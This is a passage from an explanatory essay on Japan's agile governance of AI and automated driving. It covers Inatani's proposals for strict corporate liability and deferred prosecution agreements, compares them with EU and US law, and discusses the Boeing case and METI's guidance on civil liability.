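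### What has Japan changed?

The government set up a committee on digital reform in November 2021 and made agile governance one of its guiding principles. Inatani sat on the committee's working group at the Digital Agency, according to his World Economic Forum profile, *Tatsuhiko Inatani*, and later on the agency's panel for reforming digital rules.

The agency's largest project concerns what officials call "analogue" rules, which require a person to inspect something by eye, visit a site, stay at a workplace, teach a course face to face or put up a paper notice. Suga reported that by September 2023 officials had found 9,669 such provisions in statutes and another 2,536 in notices and directives. The plan was to rewrite them so that they no longer specified which technology to use. For example, a rule that requires an inspector to look at a bridge could be changed to let a drone do it. The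 agency also developed a "Technology Map" that matches the purpose of a rule with technologies that could serve it, so that companies can propose replacements.

Inatani sees this as the beginning of a move away from rules that prescribe one correct method, and hopes it will reach laws like the Road Traffic Act. It removes obstacles, but letting a drone inspect a bridge does not make anyone ask whether the inspections are finding the right faults. An older reform comes closer to the full model because it gives companies more freedom once they have shown that they can manage the risk. Plants that handle high-pressure gas normally shut down once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, those with modern sensors and an advanced risk management system can run for up to eight years without stopping, though they must still carry out inspections.

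Parliament passed Japan's first general AI law, the AI Promotion Act, in 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September that year. It created a strategic headquarters under the prime minister to draw up a national plan. Ministries can ask companies for information, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and issue guidance or advice. Companies must cooperate with government measures and try to use AI to become more efficient, but the act has no direct penalties for those that don't. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, recounts that in February 2024 a team in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a stricter bill, with notification and reporting duties for advanced AI. The cabinet's bill a year later contained no new regulations of that kind.

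Japan's general rules on AI are "soft law", meaning guidelines that nobody is legally bound to follow. People often use the term for this approach, but it does not describe Japanese law on AI as a whole. Yoshinaga calls the system a hybrid, because binding laws already cover areas such as high-speed financial trading, digital platforms and automated driving. The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* (2026) similarly describes a combination of existing law and voluntary guidelines. "Soft law" is a particularly poor description of the rules for driverless taxis, Inatani's own main concern, because their operators need a permit and must obey Article 75-22 regardless of the AI guidelines.

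Ichikawa warns that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized companies and that malicious users will ignore them. Agile governance assumes that a company wants to run the cycle, or at least has something to lose if it doesn't.

### The contrast with Europe and America

In 2023 Inatani called foreign approaches more conservative than Japan's, and used the European Union's draft AI Act as his example. He thought Article 14's duty of human oversight preserved the old picture of people ruling over things. He took Article 5's ban on certain kinds of manipulation as a sign of suspicion towards any machine that influences people's decisions or feelings.

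The EU adopted the act in 2024 with both articles in it, but the contrast is now less sharp than Inatani made it. The manipulation ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It does not cover a care robot that cheers its owner up enough to go for a walk. The oversight duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 or later. Cars come mostly under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 14 does not directly govern a driverless taxi. The act also requires companies to manage the risks of high-risk systems throughout their working life, much as agile governance does. The remaining difference is that European companies can face large fines if they fail to do so.

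In his 2024 slides, Inatani describes Europe's attachment to central control and America's attachment to decentralisation as obstacles to practising agile governance. He suggests that Japan could make its own model a global standard and give Japanese industry an advantage. KILAP's 2025 report similarly describes complex legislation in Europe and a free market in America. American federal policy has since moved further towards a free market. *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, Habuka's October 2025 account for CSIS, notes that the American AI plan of that July aimed at technological dominance and emphasised easing regulation.

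Japan mixes the European and American approaches. Its road traffic law is detailed and binding, in the European style, while its AI Promotion Act has no penalties and leaves companies about as free as American advocates of light regulation would want. Inatani's alternative requires that companies be free to choose their methods and face serious consequences if they abuse that freedom. So far, Japan has made more progress on granting the freedom than on establishing the consequences.

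### Do flexible rules satisfy the rule of law?

Under the rule of law, people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act, and an independent court should be able to correct officials who misuse their power. Detailed rules, even bad ones, serve the first aim well. A law that only required taxi companies to "operate safely" would leave them guessing what a judge might later decide.

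The study group did consider this. Its vice-chair, the law professor George Shishido, wrote in the 2020 report that courts should help find and correct failures in the new system, and described a working judiciary as a foundation of trust. Habuka later presented the group with draft principles for the G7 countries. According to METI's minutes, the principles included fair procedure in cyber-physical systems, public deliberation and review by the courts.

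Inatani replies that agile governance keeps the oldest purpose of government, controlling forces that have power over people's lives. A taxi company that decides how much danger pedestrians must accept has such power, and leaving it alone until parliament finds the perfect rule would not protect anyone. This argument supports controlling the company, but a court can do so only if it can tell whether the company has met its goal. A court could apply a limit on injuries per million kilometres, but it would struggle to decide whether a taxi service had contributed enough to human happiness.

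Voluntary guidelines can bind companies in practice, even though parliament never voted on them and a company may have no formal decision to challenge in court. Yoshinaga explains that Japanese companies follow them partly because they fear losing government support or facing stricter regulation later. Totaro's *Agile Governance and Artificial Intelligence*, presented in August 2026, still lists accountability and legal certainty among the weaknesses of the Japanese approach. Oberlaender also finds the conflict between certainty and adaptability unresolved.

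Publishing the standards, giving reasons for each change and letting companies and accident victims challenge them in court would help. None of these measures requires rules to stay fixed for years, so agile governance and the rule of law are compatible in principle. Victims would still need a way to get the facts from an unwilling company, and Inatani wants liability law to provide it.

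## How would Inatani make companies answer for AI accidents?

Inatani would make a company pay for the accidents its AI causes, even if no one was careless, and pay far more if it hides what it knows. A company that reported honestly and fixed the problem could avoid prosecution. The scheme draws on law and economics, in which scholars treat a legal penalty as a price and study how a company would respond to it.

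### Paying for every accident

In an example with invented numbers, a driverless taxi company has ten accidents a year, and each does ¥20 million of harm. Under strict liability, the company pays ¥200 million. A better night camera would cost ¥60 million a year and prevent four accidents, saving ¥80 million in compensation. The company buys it, and its total cost falls to ¥180 million. A second camera would cost another ¥50 million and prevent one more accident. That would save only ¥20 million, so the company doesn't buy it.

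This approach appeals to Inatani because no judge or official has to decide how many cameras a careful company would fit, and he doubts that outsiders know enough to decide. If the price of the second camera falls to ¥15 million next year, the company will buy it without waiting for a rule change. Victims benefit too, because they only have to prove that the taxi hurt them, not what was wrong with its software.

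The method depends on courts setting damages at the right amount. If they awarded only ¥10 million for each accident, the first camera would save the company ¥40 million, and it would not buy that one either. A company with no money has little reason to fear damages. Even when damages are set correctly, the company knowingly leaves six accidents a year unprevented. An injured pedestrian may not accept this as the best available result, even if an economist does.

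### Why a company might keep quiet

Strict liability can backfire when a company can hide what happened. Inatani takes this point from the American law professors Arlen and Kraakman, whose *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) is mainly about employees who break the law deliberately. In their example, a company that does not monitor its staff has five offences, each with a one-in-five chance of detection, so it expects to pay one fine. Monitoring cuts the offences to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two, because the company's own records can become evidence against it. The company now expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring, so it does not monitor. A bigger fine only strengthens this incentive, because the company expects to pay half a fine more if it monitors.

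The same thing can happen after the event. Say a taxi company finds that its staff faked a safety test. The authorities have a 20% chance of finding out, and the fine is ¥1 billion (again, invented numbers), so staying silent costs the company ¥200 million on average. If it would pay the full ¥1 billion after confessing, it has a strong financial reason to say nothing. For the company to be better off reporting, the total cost of doing so, including the investigation and any lost customers, has to be less than ¥200 million.

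But a discount can make cheating profitable. If faking the test saves ¥150 million and a company that confesses pays ¥100 million, it can cheat, confess and still be ¥50 million better off. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show more generally that discounts for self-reporting or for compliance programmes can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises research which finds that crime first falls and then rises as punishment for companies that report becomes milder.

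Arlen and Kraakman would set high penalties and reduce them for companies that monitor and report, but still make those companies pay for the harm. If the fine were ¥2 billion, the cheating company would pay ¥400 million on average by staying silent. The law could then charge it ¥200 million if it confessed, which is less than that but more than it gained by cheating.

### The American model

American DPAs, which postpone charges while a company cooperates and reforms, use this incentive. The company pays a smaller fine than it otherwise would, but may also have to compensate victims and hire an independent monitor. The prosecutor drops the case if the company keeps its promises and resumes it if the company breaks them.

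In the January 2024 slides, Inatani lists the pressures that push American companies to sign DPAs. A company is liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it told them not to. Fines are very large, and listed companies that sign DPAs pay more than $100 million on average. An indictment or conviction can also cost a company its licences, which Inatani compares to a death sentence. A company cannot refuse to hand over documents by claiming the right against self-incrimination, as a person sometimes can. And an employee who reports certain economic crimes that the authorities did not know about can receive 10–30% of the fine.

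In the final report of a project on corporate sanctions, Inatani describes Japanese corporate fines as remarkably low by international standards. If Japan copied the agreements without the pressures that accompany them abroad, companies would have little reason to sign them. Inatani therefore proposes new sanctions as well as a way for companies to avoid them.

### How the proposal changed

Inatani presented an early version of his proposal to METI's study group in August 2020. To get a product certified, a company would identify and declare the product's risks. If an accident fell within the declared risks, the company would pay damages and the criminal case would end. If the accident came from a risk that nobody could have calculated, which Inatani called "uncertainty", the company would be immune from damages. It would instead negotiate improvements with the authorities while an expert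 committee held an inquiry and a public scheme compensated the victim. The lessons from this process would turn the uncertainty into a known risk, so the company would pay damages if the same kind of accident happened again.

This version relies heavily on whoever checks the declarations. A declaration that "the car may fail to detect a pedestrian" would cover almost any collision with a pedestrian and end the criminal case each time. A very narrow declaration might let the company avoid damages by presenting an ordinary failure as unexpected.

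In 2021 Inatani applied the idea to attacks on critical infrastructure, including self-driving systems. Interfering with such a system without permission would itself be a crime. The company running the system would be strictly liable, under both civil and criminal law, for serious harm caused by the attack. A DPA could reduce or cancel that liability if the company proved that its risk management was sound, handed over the necessary information and promised to deal with the problem.

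Strict criminal liability is in tension with the culpability principle. In the January 2024 version, Inatani responds by proposing that a new body, separate from the prosecutors, handle enforcement. Prosecutors could charge an individual only after that body referred the case. This reduces the tension but does not remove it, because a penalty large enough to deter a global company may feel like punishment whoever imposes it.

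The 2024 version also makes the company pay the victim first. The company can recover the payment from the state only if it proves that the accident came from an "unknown unknown", a risk it could not have known existed even after a proper search. Compulsory insurance covers companies that cannot afford to pay. Because insurance can make a company careless, Inatani wants insurers to compare what the company told them with the information revealed under the agreements. Taxpayers bear the cost of accidents for which the company is immune, on the grounds that the state chose to bring in the technology and most people benefit from it.

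The government working group on driverless cars preferred to keep the existing concepts of negligence and defect, and to tie them to safety standards that officials would update using data on accidents and near misses. In later slides, Inatani starts from that position and focuses on financial penalties for concealment. A company that found a problem and reported it at once would pay the least. One that hid the problem briefly before reporting it would pay more, and one that hid it for a long time would pay more still. The penalty would be higher again for companies that waited until they were caught, and highest for those that then refused to cooperate. In bad cases, the authorities could order a reform plan and make the company pay for an outside monitor. They would make both measures public so that customers could judge whether the company had changed.

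### A driverless-car accident under the 2024 scheme

In the invented crash, a self-driving car treated the road as empty because a roadside sensor sent no signal. Under the January version, the car's maker would compensate the pedestrian without arguing about fault. The taxi operator would also be liable if the way it ran the car materially affected the car's behavior.

The maker gives its logs and design records to the enforcement body and the accident investigators. It agrees to correct the software, and to reform its organisation if the investigators find a problem there. If an employee knowingly put a substandard car on the road, the maker helps identify that person. In return, the enforcement body postpones proceedings.

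A committee of experts then decides whether the state reimburses the maker. If the maker never tested what the car would do when sensor reports stopped, it bears the cost, because a proper search would have found the danger. If it did test this, but the sensor had an undocumented power-saving mode that nobody could reasonably have discovered, the state reimburses it. Either way, other car makers learn about the problem and officials can change the safety standard, so the next maker whose car does the same thing cannot call it an unknown unknown. The maker of the taxi that mistook a man with an umbrella for a road sign would not be reimbursed even the first time, because its developers knew that it would miss some pedestrians.

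The scheme is less clear about how the car maker and the sensor operator should share the cost. In 2020 Inatani suggested that certification, liability law or contracts could settle this, while noting that powerful suppliers might dictate the contracts. According to the Digital Agency's *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第6回)議事録* (2024), the minutes of the working group's May meeting, he acknowledged that the group had not directly dealt with accidents involving several cooperating systems, which he considers the most typical of Society 5.0.

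### Can anyone prove that a risk was unknowable?

Immunity brings back some of the incentive to hide evidence that strict liability was meant to remove. If a company has to pay for every accident, it gains little in a damages case by hiding its test results. But if it can recover the money by showing that a risk was unknowable, it has a reason to hide an engineer's email that predicted the accident.

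Nobody can search every possible situation, so the committee would in effect judge whether the company had searched hard enough. This is close to a negligence test, except that experts would decide instead of a court and the victim would already have been paid. The committee could check whether the company had looked for dangerous interactions as well as broken parts, and whether other companies had seen something similar. But accidents often look obvious in hindsight, and many of the people best qualified to judge will have worked in the industry. Inatani wants the new safety agency to recruit such people, which would give it expertise but could make it too sympathetic to their former employers.

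The evidence may not exist either. At the same meeting Hatano, who had worked on the question with the car makers' association, explained that a car records a near miss only if something triggers the recording, such as sudden braking. Engineers have to choose the triggers in advance, so a situation that nobody imagined may leave no record, and those are the situations in which a company would claim immunity.

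To deter lying, Inatani proposes heavy sanctions for false statements and rewards for whistleblowers. These would help when somebody inside the company knew about the risk, but not when the company had avoided finding out, unless the committee was strict about what counts as a proper search.

### Do these agreements stop companies from offending again?

Yoshikai, another member of the working group, told the May meeting that some American companies had continued to break the law after signing DPAs and setting up compliance programmes. Inatani replied that the authorities had uncovered far more cases with the agreements than without them, and that a company that broke its promises faced sanctions. He also asked for a comparison with what would happen without the agreements. That is the right comparison, but uncovering more cases does not show that companies are committing fewer offences.

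The available figures do not settle the matter. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the American deputy attorney general, said that 10–20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This is a share of settlements, not a reoffending rate, and large companies have more opportunities to offend, but it does show that a settlement often fails to end the problem. Coffee (2022) says in *Crime and the Corporation* that the American system has become "more carrots than sticks" and that even record fines seldom affect a company's share price.

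Boeing's case is a useful test because it involved dangerous software. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In January 2021 Boeing signed a DPA on a charge of conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including $500 million for the victims' families. In May 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. Prosecutors made a new agreement without a guilty plea, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025. Boeing avoided a conviction even after the department said it had broken the agreement, which weakens Inatani's reply. His scheme would need an enforcement body willing to carry out its threats against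 a company the country depended on.

### Guilty executives and the victims' families

An agreement with a company can also protect the people who run it. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined American deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014 and found that prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the cases. In the Boeing case, prosecutors charged one person, a former technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

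Inatani's scheme requires companies to help investigate employees who behaved especially badly. But directors would negotiate the agreement, and they might blame a junior engineer to protect themselves. The enforcement body could insist on seeing evidence about senior managers before agreeing. It would also need to be willing to refer those managers for prosecution, since prosecutors could not act without a referral.

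Inatani's evidence for concentrating on companies comes partly from the 2020–2023 project. The researchers tried to measure company culture by mapping the personal networks inside companies from public data. Inatani reports, as a provisional finding, that companies dominated by closed networks are more prone to break the law and to damage their own long-term value. He thinks the Japanese habit of seeing people in terms of their relationships makes this worse, and concludes that sanctions should aim to change how people in a company connect with one another. The final report gives no figures and says the method is not yet fully established. Even if the finding holds, it does not show that a sanction can open up a closed network, or that punishing the people at its centre would work less well.

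Compensation may not be enough for bereaved families. An association for families of people killed in traffic crimes began sending representatives and its lawyer to the working group as observers in February 2024, according to the Digital Agency's *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第3回)議事録* (2024). A deferred prosecution gives families an admission by the company but no verdict, whereas a trial can give them a public finding that somebody did wrong. Some relatives of the Boeing victims fought the company's deferred prosecution agreement in court for years, and a judge ruled that prosecutors should have consulted them before making it.

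Inatani's 2020 slides include hearing from victims when the parties negotiate a solution. A public hearing and a published account of what the company did would meet some of the demands of victims' families, but would not satisfy people who believe that whoever caused a death should go to prison.

### What the law provides now

Japan has not adopted Inatani's scheme, but people hurt by cars already have strong protection. Nakagawa (2019), in *自動運転をめぐる法的責任*, describes a special law that makes whoever operates a vehicle liable for injuries almost regardless of fault, backed by compulsory insurance and state compensation. The government's policy for highly automated cars was to keep this system and make it easier for insurers to recover the money from manufacturers. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi should therefore already receive compensation. Inatani's scheme would add pressure on the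 manufacturer, which at present does not bear the cost unless somebody proves a defect or negligence. An insurer may not try if proving it would cost more than the claim is worth.

Outside road accidents, victims have less protection. Japan's product liability law covers physical goods, so it applies to a robot with faulty software but not to software on its own. METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) explains how existing law might apply to AI, but it creates no new rules and does not bind the courts. When AI only assists a person, METI expects that person to take the same care as they would without it, and thinks the developer will rarely be liable to third parties. It cites a 2018 case in which a driver followed a navigation system down an overgrown road and scratched the car. The court held that the driver should have judged the road for himself,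 and the manufacturers did not have to pay.

For AI that replaces human judgement, the user's duty is to set up a sound process and run it properly. Shirane and Yasuda (2026), in a law-firm newsletter, describe METI's example of an inspection company whose AI very rarely misses a blade in a handbag. If the company designed the process well, trained its reviewers and kept checking the AI's accuracy, it would probably not be negligent when a missed blade cut a customer. The customer might still have a claim against the bag's manufacturer. Under Inatani's strict liability, the business that developed or ran the AI would have to pay.

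METI also says that a company's efforts to follow the official AI guidelines can count in its favour when a court considers negligence. That gives careful companies part of the reward Inatani wants for them. Japan has done less about the penalties. Since June 2018, prosecutors have been able to offer suspects, including companies, leniency, but only in return for evidence against someone else. In the first case, that July, a power-plant company avoided charges over a bribe in Thailand by helping prosecutors to charge three of its former executives. The system covers listed economic, drug and firearms offences, not negligence causing death, and it does not let prosecutors make a company's own reform a condition of leniency. Japan's competition law comes closer to what Inatani wants, because the first company to report a cartel before an investigation begins can avoid the financial penalty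 entirely.

The European Union has gone further on compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely.

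Even with these presumptions, the victim must still establish a defect, whereas Inatani's strict liability does not require one. The directive also keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it, and Japanese law has a similar defence. Both resemble Inatani's immunity for unknown unknowns, except that a manufacturer who succeeds with the defence owes the victim nothing under product liability law. Under his 2024 scheme, the victim would keep the money and the state would repay the company.
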